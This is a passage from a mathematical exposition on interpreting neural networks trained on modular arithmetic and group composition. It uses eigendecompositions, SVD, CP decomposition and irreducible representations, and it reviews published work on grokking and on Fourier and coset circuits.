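with a limited set of frequencies f and positive amplitudes A_f. Every cosine reaches its maximum where a + b equals c, and elsewhere the cosines partly cancel. In exact arithmetic one frequency would be enough for a prime p. For p = 97, however, the runner-up would get cos(2π/97), or 99.8%, of the top logit. Adding frequencies widens this margin because their runners-up fall on different residues.

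To find the spectrum, start with one frequency and c = 0, and write θ for 2πf/p. Since

cos(θ(a + b)) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb,

the matrix is A_f(ggᵀ − hhᵀ), where g has the entries cos θa and h has the entries sin θa. The two vectors are perpendicular, and each has squared length p/2, because squared sines and cosines average one half over whole cycles. Multiplying the matrix by g therefore gives (A_f·p/2)g, and multiplying it by h gives −(A_f·p/2)h. Each frequency contributes a positive eigenvalue with a cosine eigenvector and an equal negative eigenvalue with a sine eigenvector. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular, so these remain eigenvectors when we add more frequencies.

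For another answer c, we can write a + b − c as (a − c/2) + (b − c/2). This shifts the waves by c/2 but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so all p interaction matrices have the same spectrum.

With p = 97 and three frequencies of amplitudes 3, 2 and 1, the eigenvalues are ±145.5, ±97 and ±48.5, and the other 91 are zero. The ideal table has the same form, with every frequency from 1 to 48 at amplitude 2/97 plus a constant of 1/97, so every pair of eigenvalues is ±1.

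These are the eigenvalues of M_c itself, which is symmetric because a + b = b + a. The larger matrix for the joined input (x, y) has eigenvalues ±σ/2 for each singular value σ, so an amplitude of 3 gives +72.75 and −72.75, each twice. Its eigenvectors have all the ambiguity of the SVD, so it is better to decompose M_c directly.

### Rotation within a pair and mixing between pairs

SVD cannot separate the cosine from the sine of the same frequency, because both have the singular value A_f·p/2. The matrix maps the wave cos(θa − φ) to a multiple of cos(θa + φ), so these two waves form a valid pair of singular vectors for any φ. When the frequencies have different amplitudes, each singular vector has a single frequency, and only its phase is arbitrary. The eigendecomposition also determines the phase, because the cosine and the sine have eigenvalues of opposite sign.

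When two frequencies have equal amplitudes, the eigendecomposition also fails to separate them. Any linear combination of the two cosines is an eigenvector with the same positive eigenvalue, and SVD can mix both cosines with both sines.

Two eigenvalues are unlikely to be exactly equal in a trained network, but nearly equal eigenvalues have much the same effect. Suppose p = 97 and two amplitudes are 2 and 1.98, so the positive eigenvalues are 97 and 96.03, and imperfect training has added an error that couples the two cosine waves with strength 0.5. On these waves, the matrix acts like the 2×2 matrix with rows (97, 0.5) and (0.5, 96.03), whose eigenvectors lie 23° away from the pure waves. About 15% of each eigenvector's squared length comes from the other frequency, although the error is only half a percent of the eigenvalues. If the amplitudes were 2 and 1, the same error would turn the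 eigenvectors by only 0.6°.

An analyst who looked at single eigenvectors instead of the subspace they span might wrongly conclude that the network combines two frequencies in one step.

### The transformer that revealed the pattern

The form with a few cosines comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer ReLU transformer with 512 hidden units in its MLP on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 input pairs. The network fitted these pairs early on but generalised to the rest only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

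The Fourier transform of the embedding matrix had appreciable weight at only six frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues fitted the logits with a weighted sum of cosines of a + b − c, one for each of the five frequencies. The fit had five coefficients and explained 95% of the variance in the 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits. Replacing the logits with the fitted values reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

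They did not compute the eigenvalues of the interaction matrices, but the fit implies that each of the 113 matrices should have about ten large ones, in five pairs of equal size and opposite sign. Ten directions likewise accounted for nearly all of the matrix from the MLP's hidden units to the logits. Restricting the hidden activity to these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly.

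Ablations confirmed that the network depended on the five frequencies. Deleting any one of them from the logits raised the loss considerably, whereas deleting every frequency except these five lowered it by 70%.

Some of the amplitudes were close together. Nanda and colleagues measured how strongly the hidden units supplied the cosine terms to the logits and found 44.1, 42.2 and 44.8 for frequencies 14, 35 and 41, and 66.6 and 63.0 for 42 and 52. If the logits have the same proportions, frequencies 14 and 41 differ in amplitude by less than 2%. If the 5% of variance that the fit missed were spread evenly over all directions, it would typically couple two waves with a strength of about 0.34 on the same scale, which is about half the gap between 44.1 and 44.8. By this rough estimate, the eigenvectors for frequencies 14 and 41 could easily be mixtures of the two, even though the Fourier transform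 separates them cleanly.

The same analysis helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network performed with only its five final frequencies, and how much its training loss rose without them. The network mostly memorised for the first 1,400 epochs. The frequencies then grew until about epoch 9,400 while the test loss stayed high. The test loss fell suddenly afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. The algorithm later became known as the "clock", and a later section compares it with an alternative called the "pizza".

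### Exact weights for a quadratic network

In the same month, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gave a formula for the weights of a much simpler network. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, so the network is a bilinear layer with L = R.

Each hidden unit has one frequency. For inputs a and b, it computes (cos(θa + φ₁) + cos(θb + φ₂))², and its weight to output c is cos(θc + φ₃). The square contains the cross-term

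2 cos(θa + φ₁) cos(θb + φ₂) = cos(θ(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(θ(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

Multiplying this by the output weight produces, among other terms, half of cos(θ(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). Gromov sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, so the phase disappears from this term and every unit contributes to the same peak. The other terms still depend on φ₁ and φ₂, so they average out over many units if those phases are random.

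Gromov's solution uses all the frequencies equally. As the network gets wider, their sum approaches the ideal table, but the eigenvectors become harder to identify.

Gromov also trained such networks, with modulus 97 in the reported examples. Plain gradient descent with squared error and no regularisation was enough to produce grokking when 49% of the pairs were used for training. The trained weights were close to periodic, and the phase difference φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered strongly around zero, more tightly with the optimiser AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than networks with randomly chosen phases, presumably because training can adjust the phases to cancel better. The trained networks remained somewhat noisy, and their weights were less concentrated in frequency than those of the exact solution.

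### Rank and truncation in a recurrent network

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, used SVD to look for this structure in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and updates an internal state. The network had a state of 256 numbers and learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs, reaching zero test loss after about 4,000 epochs.

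Rangamani decomposed the four stored weight matrices and looked for the smallest number of leading singular components that kept accuracy at 100%. The embedding, the matrix from the embedding to the state, and the matrix from the state to the logits each needed 12. The matrix that updates the state needed 32. Keeping only the other components reduced accuracy to 0.885%, which is chance for 113 possible answers.

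A Fourier transform showed six frequencies throughout the network: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Six cosines and six sines account for the rank of 12. In other runs with 30% to 70% of the data, the networks used six to eight frequencies, and the rank of the three matrices was always twice the number of frequencies.

The 12 leading singular vectors of the matrix from the state to the logits formed six consecutive pairs, each dominated by one frequency. Those of the embedding did not, and its first component combined waves of frequencies 47 and 29 in comparable amounts. Nearly equal singular values would produce such mixtures, but they could also arise because the next layer can compensate for changes to the embedding. The interaction matrices would allow a cleaner test, because such compensated changes do not affect them.

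Rangamani also projected the final state onto the singular vectors and fitted the result with α cos(θ(a + b)) + β sin(θ(a + b)). The relative errors were between 0.3% and 1.7%. Fitting both α and β was right because the phase of a singular vector within its pair is arbitrary.

The network's frequencies were partly redundant. Removing any one of the six left it at least 99.4% accurate. Removing 47 and 29 together left accuracy at 100%, but also removing 54 reduced it to 87.3%, and then removing 6 reduced it to 28.3%. With 15 also gone it was 6.2%, and without all six it was at chance. These results are compatible with the damage Nanda and colleagues saw from removing one frequency, because they measured loss, and a smaller margin between the logits raises the loss long before it changes the answer.

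### How training arrives at these frequencies

Two analyses from 2026 explain where the frequencies come from and when to expect ties. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units on the complete addition table for p = 23. Each unit ended up with a single frequency. Together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies, with nearly equal magnitudes and phases spread evenly around the circle.

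This network had the same input weights for both numbers, so φ₁ = φ₂. Some of the terms that cancel in Gromov's solution then survive. For an idealised version with squared activations, He and colleagues proved that the logit for answer c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[a + b = c] + (p/4)·([2a = c] + [2b = c]),

where a bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. The correct answer gets the largest logit, but there are smaller false peaks at twice each input.

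The largest eigenvalues of this formula can be misleading. For p = 23 and a given c, the eigenvalue +11.5 occurs 10 times and −11.5 occurs 11 times. The other two, about 33.3 and −21.8, come from the false peaks and the constant, so an analyst who examined only the top eigenvectors would be looking at an imperfection of the solution. The false peaks depend on one input at a time, so they disappear if we keep only the cross-terms between a and b. The remaining matrix is a multiple of the ideal table minus its average, and all its nonzero singular values are equal.

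The calculation assumes squared activations, whereas the trained network used ReLU. He et al. tested how much this matters by swapping the activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares, fourth powers or absolute values, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with cubes or no nonlinearity. The learned solution evidently relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, and squaring is a good enough substitute for that part.

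In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived the Fourier modes from the training data. For each value a of the first input, they tabulated how often each second input b occurs with each answer. For the complete addition table, each of these tables is the matrix of a cyclic shift by a places, divided by p. All such shifts have the same eigenvectors, the Fourier modes. When the weights are small, these tables appear in the leading terms of the gradient, so the training equations separate by frequency, and the derivation doesn't have to assume a Fourier basis.

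For one hidden unit and one frequency, let u and v be the strengths of that frequency in the weights for the two inputs, and w its strength in the output weights. They are complex numbers, so each has a size and a phase. Their approximate equations are

du/dt = C w v̄ − λu,  dv/dt = C w ū − λv,  dw/dt = C u v − λw,

where C is a constant, λ is the weight decay and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. Each strength grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If the phases agree and all three sizes equal u, the equations reduce to du/dt = Cu² − λu, so a frequency grows only if it starts above λ/C.

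This kind of growth turns small initial advantages into large ones. With C = 1 and no weight decay, a frequency that starts at 0.11 reaches 11 by time 9, while one that starts at 0.10 reaches only 1. He and colleagues describe this competition as a lottery, in which the frequency with a large initial size and well-aligned phases takes over the unit. A wide network has many units, so every frequency is likely to win some of them, which makes nearly equal amplitudes plausible. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies had found about n/2 frequencies in one-layer MLPs, where n is the modulus, but far fewer in one-layer transformers. Ties should therefore be a greater problem for wide MLPs, although why some networks learn so few frequencies is still an open question.

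Wang and colleagues tested the approximation in two ways. For networks trained with modulus 113, the simplified gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the real one. They also trained a network with modulus 7 and 50 hidden units, and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half the units developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted it correctly for 93% of these. Random guessing would have been right about a third of the time, since modulus 7 allows only three frequencies.

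In their larger experiments, 10% of the training labels were random. Without weight decay, the network memorised the training data and got no unseen pairs right. A moderate amount let it generalise while ignoring the false labels, and too much prevented it from learning. Wang and colleagues apply their approximation only to the period when the weights are small. It also requires an activation function with a quadratic part near zero, so it doesn't directly cover ReLU.

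### Does one have to suspect the Fourier basis?

In *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, an early account of the transformer work, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) explain that the Fourier transform was a natural tool because most activations inside the network had already been observed to be periodic. Nanda also mentions there that the first two principal components of the trained embedding form a circle. Principal components, the directions in which data vary most, can be computed without knowing anything about Fourier modes.

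An analyst who doesn't know about Fourier modes could still learn a lot from the spectrum alone, if the amplitudes are distinct. The eigenvalues are few, come in opposite pairs, and are the same for every answer. To see what a pair represents, the analyst can plot each residue as a point whose coordinates are its entries in the positive and negative eigenvectors. The points all lie at distance √(2/p) from the origin, and the angle from each residue to the next is always the same, which makes it clear that the network adds by rotation. Plotting a single eigenvector against the residues would be less helpful, because a wave with 41 cycles over 113 points looks jagged.

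When amplitudes are tied, this plot can fail, but comparing two answers still works. For a network of the cosine form, the product M₁M₀ rotates the plane of each frequency by 2πf/p and stretches it by (A_f·p/2)². Two frequencies with equal amplitudes have eigenvalues of the same size but at different angles. For p = 97 these angles are at least 3.7° apart, so the eigenvalues differ by at least 6.5% of their size. Small errors in the weights therefore matter much less than in the near tie above. The angles also give the frequencies, again without a Fourier transform.

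Knowing the task can also let an analyst predict what the units will learn. Wang and colleagues applied their method to XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, on the numbers 0 to 63. The shared eigenvectors of the data tables are Hadamard vectors, which consist of +1s and −1s in regular patterns. As predicted, training produced units concentrated on single Hadamard vectors. However, this prediction required the complete rule for the task, which an analyst of an unfamiliar network lacks.

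Analyzing a solution in the wrong basis can hide its structure. Gromov's construction also solves a² + b² modulo p, with waves in a² and b² instead of a and b. Plotted against a, cos(2πfa²/p) looks irregular, and an ordinary Fourier transform spreads it over many frequencies, even though the solution is just as orderly as the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds the same problem in modular multiplication, where a solution that seems dense becomes sparse in a basis suited to products.

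## Multiplication, other groups and the joint decomposition of all outputs

The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. They include every nonzero residue, so 3 is a generator modulo 7. Every prime has at least one generator g, and the exponent k for which gᵏ equals a given residue is that residue's discrete logarithm. For example, 3³ = 27 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, so the discrete logarithm of 6 is 3.

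Since multiplying powers adds their exponents, multiplication of the nonzero residues modulo 7 is addition modulo 6 with other labels. In a multiplication table ordered by exponent, each row is the row above it shifted one place to the left:

| × | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
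| **6** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **5** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

In this order, the ideal interaction matrix for each nonzero answer is anti-circulant, and waves over the exponents 0 to 5 are eigenvectors.

### The structure before the reordering

Reordering the rows and columns of a matrix in the same way reorders the entries of its eigenvectors but doesn't change its eigenvalues. The eigenvectors in the original order are therefore the same waves with their entries scrambled. The one-cycle cosine has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 over the exponents. Over the residues 1 to 6, its values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, which don't look like a wave.

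An ordinary Fourier transform over the residues doesn't give a sparse result here. For example, the complex wave exp(2πik/6), where k is the discrete logarithm modulo 7, can be extended to residue 0 by setting it to 0 there. Its transform then has magnitude √7 at all six nonzero frequencies. For any prime p, the transform of any nonconstant wave over the exponents, extended the same way, has magnitude √p at every nonzero frequency.

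An analyst who had never heard of discrete logarithms could still find the right order. The ideal matrix M_c sends residue b to c/b, so the product M₃M₁ multiplies every residue by 3. Following it from 1 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The product M₂M₁ gives two separate cycles, 1, 2, 4 and 3, 6, 5, because 2 is not a generator. (Maps such as b → c/b are reflections of the cycle, and *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) compares reflections with the feature matrices that a kernel method learns for multiplication modulo 29.)

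Multiplication differs from addition modulo a prime in that its cycle has p − 1 steps, an even number for every odd prime. Some frequencies therefore don't distinguish all the residues. With p = 7, the two-cycle wave has the same value at exponents 0 and 3, so it doesn't distinguish 1 from 6. Another wave alternates between +1 at even exponents and −1 at odd ones, and has no matching sine. It separates the squares modulo 7 (1, 2 and 4) from the other residues. Its eigenvalue is +1 when the answer is a square and −1 when it isn't, so the ideal matrices for 1, 2 and 4 have the eigenvalue +1 four times and −1 twice, and those for 3, 5 and 6 have each eigenvalue three times.

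Frequency labels also depend on the generator. Modulo 7, the only other generator is 5, which runs through the cycle backwards. Modulo 97, there are 32 generators, and switching generators relabels the frequencies, so "the network uses frequency 5" means little unless the generator is also given.

Zero has no discrete logarithm and needs separate treatment. For a nonzero answer, including the residue 0 adds a row and a column of zeros to the matrix. For the answer 0, the 7×7 matrix has 1s throughout the row and column of residue 0 and 0s elsewhere. This matrix has rank 2, and its nonzero eigenvalues are 3 and −2, with eigenvectors (3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (−2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Neither eigenvector contains any waves. A network trained on the full table has to learn this unrelated rule as well as the rotation.

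### Why one output at a time is not enough

The eigenvectors of one symmetric interaction matrix are perpendicular to each other, but those of different outputs can overlap to any degree. In modular addition, the waves for answer c are shifted by c/2, so the cosine waves of frequency f for answers c and d have a cosine similarity of cos(θ(c − d)/2), with θ = 2πf/p as before. With p = 97 and three frequencies, decomposing each answer's matrix separately gives 582 eigenvectors, six per answer, all in the same six-dimensional space.

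Complex multiplication shows what this can hide. The product of x₁ + ix₂ and y₁ + iy₂ has the real part x₁y₁ − x₂y₂ and the imaginary part x₁y₂ + x₂y₁. The interaction matrix A for the real part has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the matrix B for the imaginary part has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The eigenvectors of A lie along the axes and those of B along the diagonals, 45° away. Each output needs two products, so treating them separately gives four, the same number as the obvious formula. But three are enough:

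P₁ = x₁y₁, P₂ = x₂y₂, P₃ = (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂),

real part = P₁ − P₂, imaginary part = P₃ − P₁ − P₂.

For (1 + 2i)(3 + 4i), the three products are 3, 8 and 21, which gives −5 + 10i. The saving comes from using P₁ and P₂ in both outputs, so it cannot be found by analyzing each output separately.

The example matters for modular addition because, at each frequency, the network has to multiply exp(iθa) by exp(iθb). cos(θ(a + b − c)) is a weighted sum of the real and imaginary parts of the product.

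### Decomposing all outputs together

Pearce and colleagues suggest a joint method for cases where no meaningful output directions are known in advance. It flattens each interaction matrix into a row, stacks the rows, and takes the SVD of the result. Each singular value comes with an output direction and an interaction matrix, which can then be decomposed into eigenvectors. The full higher-order SVD also flattens the tensor formed by the interaction matrices along each of its two input indices, and returns a set of perpendicular directions for every index.

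The joint decomposition is unique up to sign when the singular values are distinct. It works well for addition with a few cosines of different amplitudes. Each frequency gives two output directions with singular value A_f·p^(3/2)/2, so three frequencies give six directions instead of 582 eigenvectors. If the amplitudes are equal, the frequencies mix as before, and for the ideal table all p singular values equal √p. Complex multiplication also has equal singular values, because its two rows, (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), are perpendicular and equally long. The decomposition does not show that three products are enough to compute it.

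The CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition writes the tensor as a sum of terms d_h ⊗ l_h ⊗ r_h. Each term multiplies one weighted sum of x by one weighted sum of y and distributes the result over the outputs, so the number of terms is the number of products. A bilinear layer is already in this form, with one term for each hidden unit, though it usually has more terms than necessary. The vectors in different terms need not be perpendicular.

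We can use two interaction matrices to determine whether the terms are unique. Suppose the l_h are linearly independent, the r_h are linearly independent, and no two of the d_h are proportional. Let M = Σ α_h l_h r_hᵀ and N = Σ β_h l_h r_hᵀ be the matrices for two different combinations of the outputs. If M and N are square and invertible, MN⁻¹ multiplies each l_h by α_h/β_h. These ratios are all different for almost any choice of the two combinations, so the l_h are the only eigenvectors of MN⁻¹, and the decomposition is unique apart from the order and scale of its parts.

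For complex multiplication, BA⁻¹ is a rotation by 90°. It has no real eigenvectors, so two real products can't be enough. Three vectors in a plane are never independent, so the argument for uniqueness fails, and the three-product formula indeed has alternatives. One can replace P₃ by (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂) and compute the imaginary part as P₁ + P₂ minus this product. There is even a continuous family. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are unit vectors at angles φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, spaced 120° apart, then

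xy = (4/3) Σ_k exp(2iφ_k)(u_k·x)(u_k·y),

and turning all three vectors by the same angle gives another solution. A trained network is free to pick any of them, so the phases of its hidden units are partly arbitrary even when the operator is fixed.

If complex numbers are allowed, two products are enough, (x₁ + ix₂)(y₁ + iy₂) and (x₁ − ix₂)(y₁ − iy₂), and this decomposition is unique. The whole addition table also has a unique decomposition, with one complex term for each of the p frequencies. In the basis of complex waves, the table becomes, up to scale, the identity tensor, which is 1 where all three indices are equal and 0 elsewhere. Yarotsky and colleagues use this tensor as their main training target. The CP decomposition therefore recovers the Fourier modes from the ideal table, even though all its singular values are equal. With real numbers, the table takes at most three products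 for each pair of opposite frequencies and one for the constant, or 145 for p = 97.

Truncating a CP decomposition is riskier than truncating an SVD, because a best approximation with fewer terms may not exist. For example, computing the outputs x₁y₁ and x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ exactly takes three products, but two can approximate them to any accuracy. Subtracting x₁y₁ from (x₁ + εx₂)(y₁ + εy₂) and dividing by ε gives x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + εx₂y₂. As ε approaches zero, so does the error εx₂y₂, but the weights, which include 1/ε, grow without limit.

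A third method looks for one change of basis that makes every matrix in a collection block-diagonal, with the same block structure in each. It gives the rotations found earlier when applied to products of two interaction matrices for modular addition, with one 2×2 block for each frequency. The method also works for operations where the order of the inputs matters.

### Blocks for a non-commutative group

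The integers under modular addition form a group, a set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element. The group S₃ consists of the six permutations of three objects, which are the identity, two rotations that move all three objects, and three swaps. Doing a swap and then a rotation gives a different result from doing them in the reverse order.

For a group, the ideal matrix M_c has a 1 wherever a·b = c. It sends b to cb⁻¹, and its transpose sends a to a⁻¹c. For two answers c and d, the product M_cM_dᵀ therefore sends a to cd⁻¹a. This map is a translation, meaning that it multiplies every element by the same fixed element, here cd⁻¹ on the left. Similarly, M_cᵀM_d multiplies the second input by d⁻¹c on the right. These products give all the translations of the group using only the interaction matrices.

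Translations that don't commute can't share a full set of eigenvectors, so some blocks must be larger than 1×1. Under Maschke's theorem, as stated in *MatrixNet* (2025), there is one basis in which all the matrices are block-diagonal with the same block sizes and no block can be divided further. The indivisible blocks are the group's irreducible representations, or irreps. Each irrep ρ assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh).

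The translations of S₃ are 6×6 matrices that split into blocks of sizes 1, 1, 2 and 2. Every translation leaves the constant vector unchanged. The sign vector, which is +1 on the identity and the rotations and −1 on the swaps, is multiplied by +1 or −1. For the 2×2 blocks, let F_j be the vector with a 1 for the two permutations that send object 1 to place j and a 0 for the other four. Translation by g turns F_j into F_g(j), so it permutes F₁, F₂ and F₃. Their differences span a plane that every translation maps to itself. The rotations turn this plane by 120°, and the swaps reflect it. Starting from object 2 gives a second plane on which the translations act in the same way. Neither plane divides further, because a 120° rotation and a reflection have no eigenvector in common.

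In general, an irrep of dimension d appears d times, and the squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the size of the group, here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The block sizes and the four-dimensional space spanned by the two planes are unique. But the division of that space into planes is arbitrary, since object 3 would have worked equally well. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same group as its example, under the name D₃ (the symmetries of a triangle), and calls the change of basis the group Fourier transform. For modular addition, it reduces to the ordinary Fourier transform.

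### The dispute over permutation networks

Researchers disagreed about these blocks in networks that learn to compose permutations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects. They concluded that the networks convert a and b into irrep matrices, multiply them, and give answer c the logit tr ρ(abc⁻¹). This logit is largest when c is correct, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity, whose matrix has the largest trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(θ(a + b − c)), so the known Fourier solution is a special case.

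In the main network, the traces of the sign irrep and the 4-dimensional "standard" irrep together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this fit lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings had rank 17 (1 + 4²) out of a possible 120. Deleting the hidden-layer directions for the product ρ(ab) in the standard irrep raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

Logits of this form determine the singular values of every interaction matrix. An irrep of dimension d with amplitude A gives the singular value 120A/d, repeated d² times, so each matrix should have one singular value for the sign and 16 equal ones for the standard irrep. Chughtai and colleagues report correlations of 0.509 for the sign and 0.767 for the standard irrep, so the sign's singular value should be about 2.7 times as large as each of the others. Yet removing the sign from the logits raised the loss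 to only 0.0006, while removing the standard irrep raised it to 7.23.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. A coset is what one gets by multiplying all the members of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the permutations that send object 1 to place 5 form a coset of the subgroup that leaves object 1 in place. S₅ has 156 subgroups, and for each hidden unit Stander and colleagues searched them all for one whose cosets account for the unit's inputs. In 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆, over 99% of the units had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most the variation within cosets was almost zero. (*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) takes up the wider question of which group-theoretic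 notions one can recover from trained networks.)

A typical unit checks whether the product ab, where b acts first, sends object i to place k. This happens when b sends i to the place from which a sends an object to k. The unit gives each of the five places a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It subtracts the number for a's place from the number for b's place, so the result is zero exactly when the two places match. When the unit is active, it lowers the logits of all answers that send i to k. The 25 pairs (i, k) together identify the permutation.

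Stander and colleagues tested this account by intervention. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only the cancellation matters. Swapping the two embeddings reduced accuracy to about 1%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They regarded this last result as evidence against the matrix account. They found no indication of matrix multiplication except for the one-dimensional sign irrep, and argued that most of the earlier evidence is equally consistent with cosets.

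The two algorithms can produce the same logits. If every unit were a perfect on-off switch, the coset circuit would count the objects that ab and c send to the same place. This count is the trace of the 5×5 permutation matrix for c⁻¹ab, which splits into the constant and the standard irrep, so it equals 1 + tr ρ(abc⁻¹). The extra 1 is the same for every answer and doesn't affect the probabilities. The two algorithms therefore have identical interaction matrices once the average matrix is subtracted. No decomposition of these matrices can tell the algorithms apart, so even when the spectrum or the whole operator matches perfectly, one has to look at the hidden units to identify the algorithm.

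### The attempt at a unified account

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did look at them again and found that both sides had described part of the same structure. For each irrep ρ, the units use a finite set of vectors that the matrices ρ(g) merely permute. For the standard irrep of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A unit with the vectors p and q from the set, and a further vector s shared by the whole circuit, has the weights

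pᵀρ(a)s for the first input, −sᵀρ(b)q for the second, and −pᵀρ(c)q for the output,

up to scale. The circuit has at least one unit for every pair (p, q). Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights have this form exactly when they belong to a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

This also explains why the networks in the earlier results learned the standard four-dimensional irrep of S₅ much more often than the other one, which is the standard irrep multiplied by the sign. The smallest permuted set for the sign-multiplied irrep has 10 vectors instead of 5, so a complete circuit needs 100 units instead of 25.

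The ideal circuit also explains the absolute-value result. The positive and negative parts of its sums balance for every answer, so taking the absolute value just doubles the logits. Doubling the logits roughly squares a loss as small as 2 × 10⁻⁶, or lowers it further if several wrong answers share the error.

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for each network. A program builds an idealised network from the explanation, checks it with a single forward pass, and bounds how far the real logits can deviate from the ideal ones. For 100 networks trained on S₅, the guarantees averaged 50.4%, with about half near 100% and the rest at 0%. The program took a third of the time needed to test every input. In many of the failures, the vector s varied between units or some pairs (p, q) were missing. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0%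 for every network, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of its assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction, so passing those tests is fairly weak evidence for the coset account.

The spectrum can rule out some algorithms, but a match leaves several candidates. For S₃, exact counting gives the singular values 3, 3, 3 and 3 after the average matrix has been subtracted. A single circuit that gives the three places the numbers 1, 0 and −1, with absolute values in place of perfect switches, gives 6, 6, 2 and 2. Both always rank the correct answer first, but an analyst who finds the second spectrum can rule out pure trace logits. Equal singular values do not rule out such circuits, because three of them, each with a different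 place at 0, add up to exactly four times the counting logits. Unequal singular values of this kind might also account for some of the 15% of logit variance that the traces did not explain in the network of Chughtai and colleagues.

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis of modular addition to every finite group. They studied networks with squared activations, trained on the complete table from small logits, and used an approximation of the loss that holds early in training. They proved that each hidden unit almost surely ends up with a single irrep and its conjugate. Its weights for the two inputs and the output have the form pᵀρ(a)s, sᵀρ(b)q and pᵀρ(c)q, the same as in the circuits of Wu and colleagues except for the signs. The theorem does not require p and q to come from a finite set, so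 concentration on cosets may be caused by ReLU. For non-commutative groups, He and colleagues have only experimental evidence that the units' outputs add up to the correct answer.

The two lines of work also lead to different expectations about which irreps networks will learn. In the experiments of He and colleagues on S₄, units learned higher-dimensional irreps more often, because random starting weights have larger components in them. In 50 ReLU networks for S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found the sign and standard irreps most often and never found the six-dimensional one. The setups used different activation functions, and He and colleagues also kept the size of each unit's weights fixed, while Chughtai and colleagues used weight decay, which favours circuits that need smaller weights.

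The order of learning is better understood. Chughtai and colleagues' main network learned the sign irrep around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. Marchetti and colleagues proved that two-layer networks with polynomial activations and very small starting weights learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. They also studied networks that compose more than two elements. A two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with k to compose k elements perfectly, whereas a recurrent network can do it in k steps by composing one element at a time.

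## Attention heads as interaction matrices

In a network for modular addition, each interaction matrix scores pairs of numbers for one possible answer. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, contains a similar matrix that scores pairs of tokens. A second matrix in the head determines how the tokens that receive attention change the logits.

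### The query-key and output-value matrices

Let xᵢ be the one-hot vector for the token at position i. The embedding matrix E turns it into the vector Exᵢ, which the head multiplies by three weight matrices to get a query W_Q Exᵢ, a key W_K Exᵢ and a value W_V Exᵢ. The score for position i attending to position j is the dot product of the query from i with the key from j, divided by √d, where d is the length of these vectors:

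sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(EᵀW_QᵀW_K E)xⱼ / √d.

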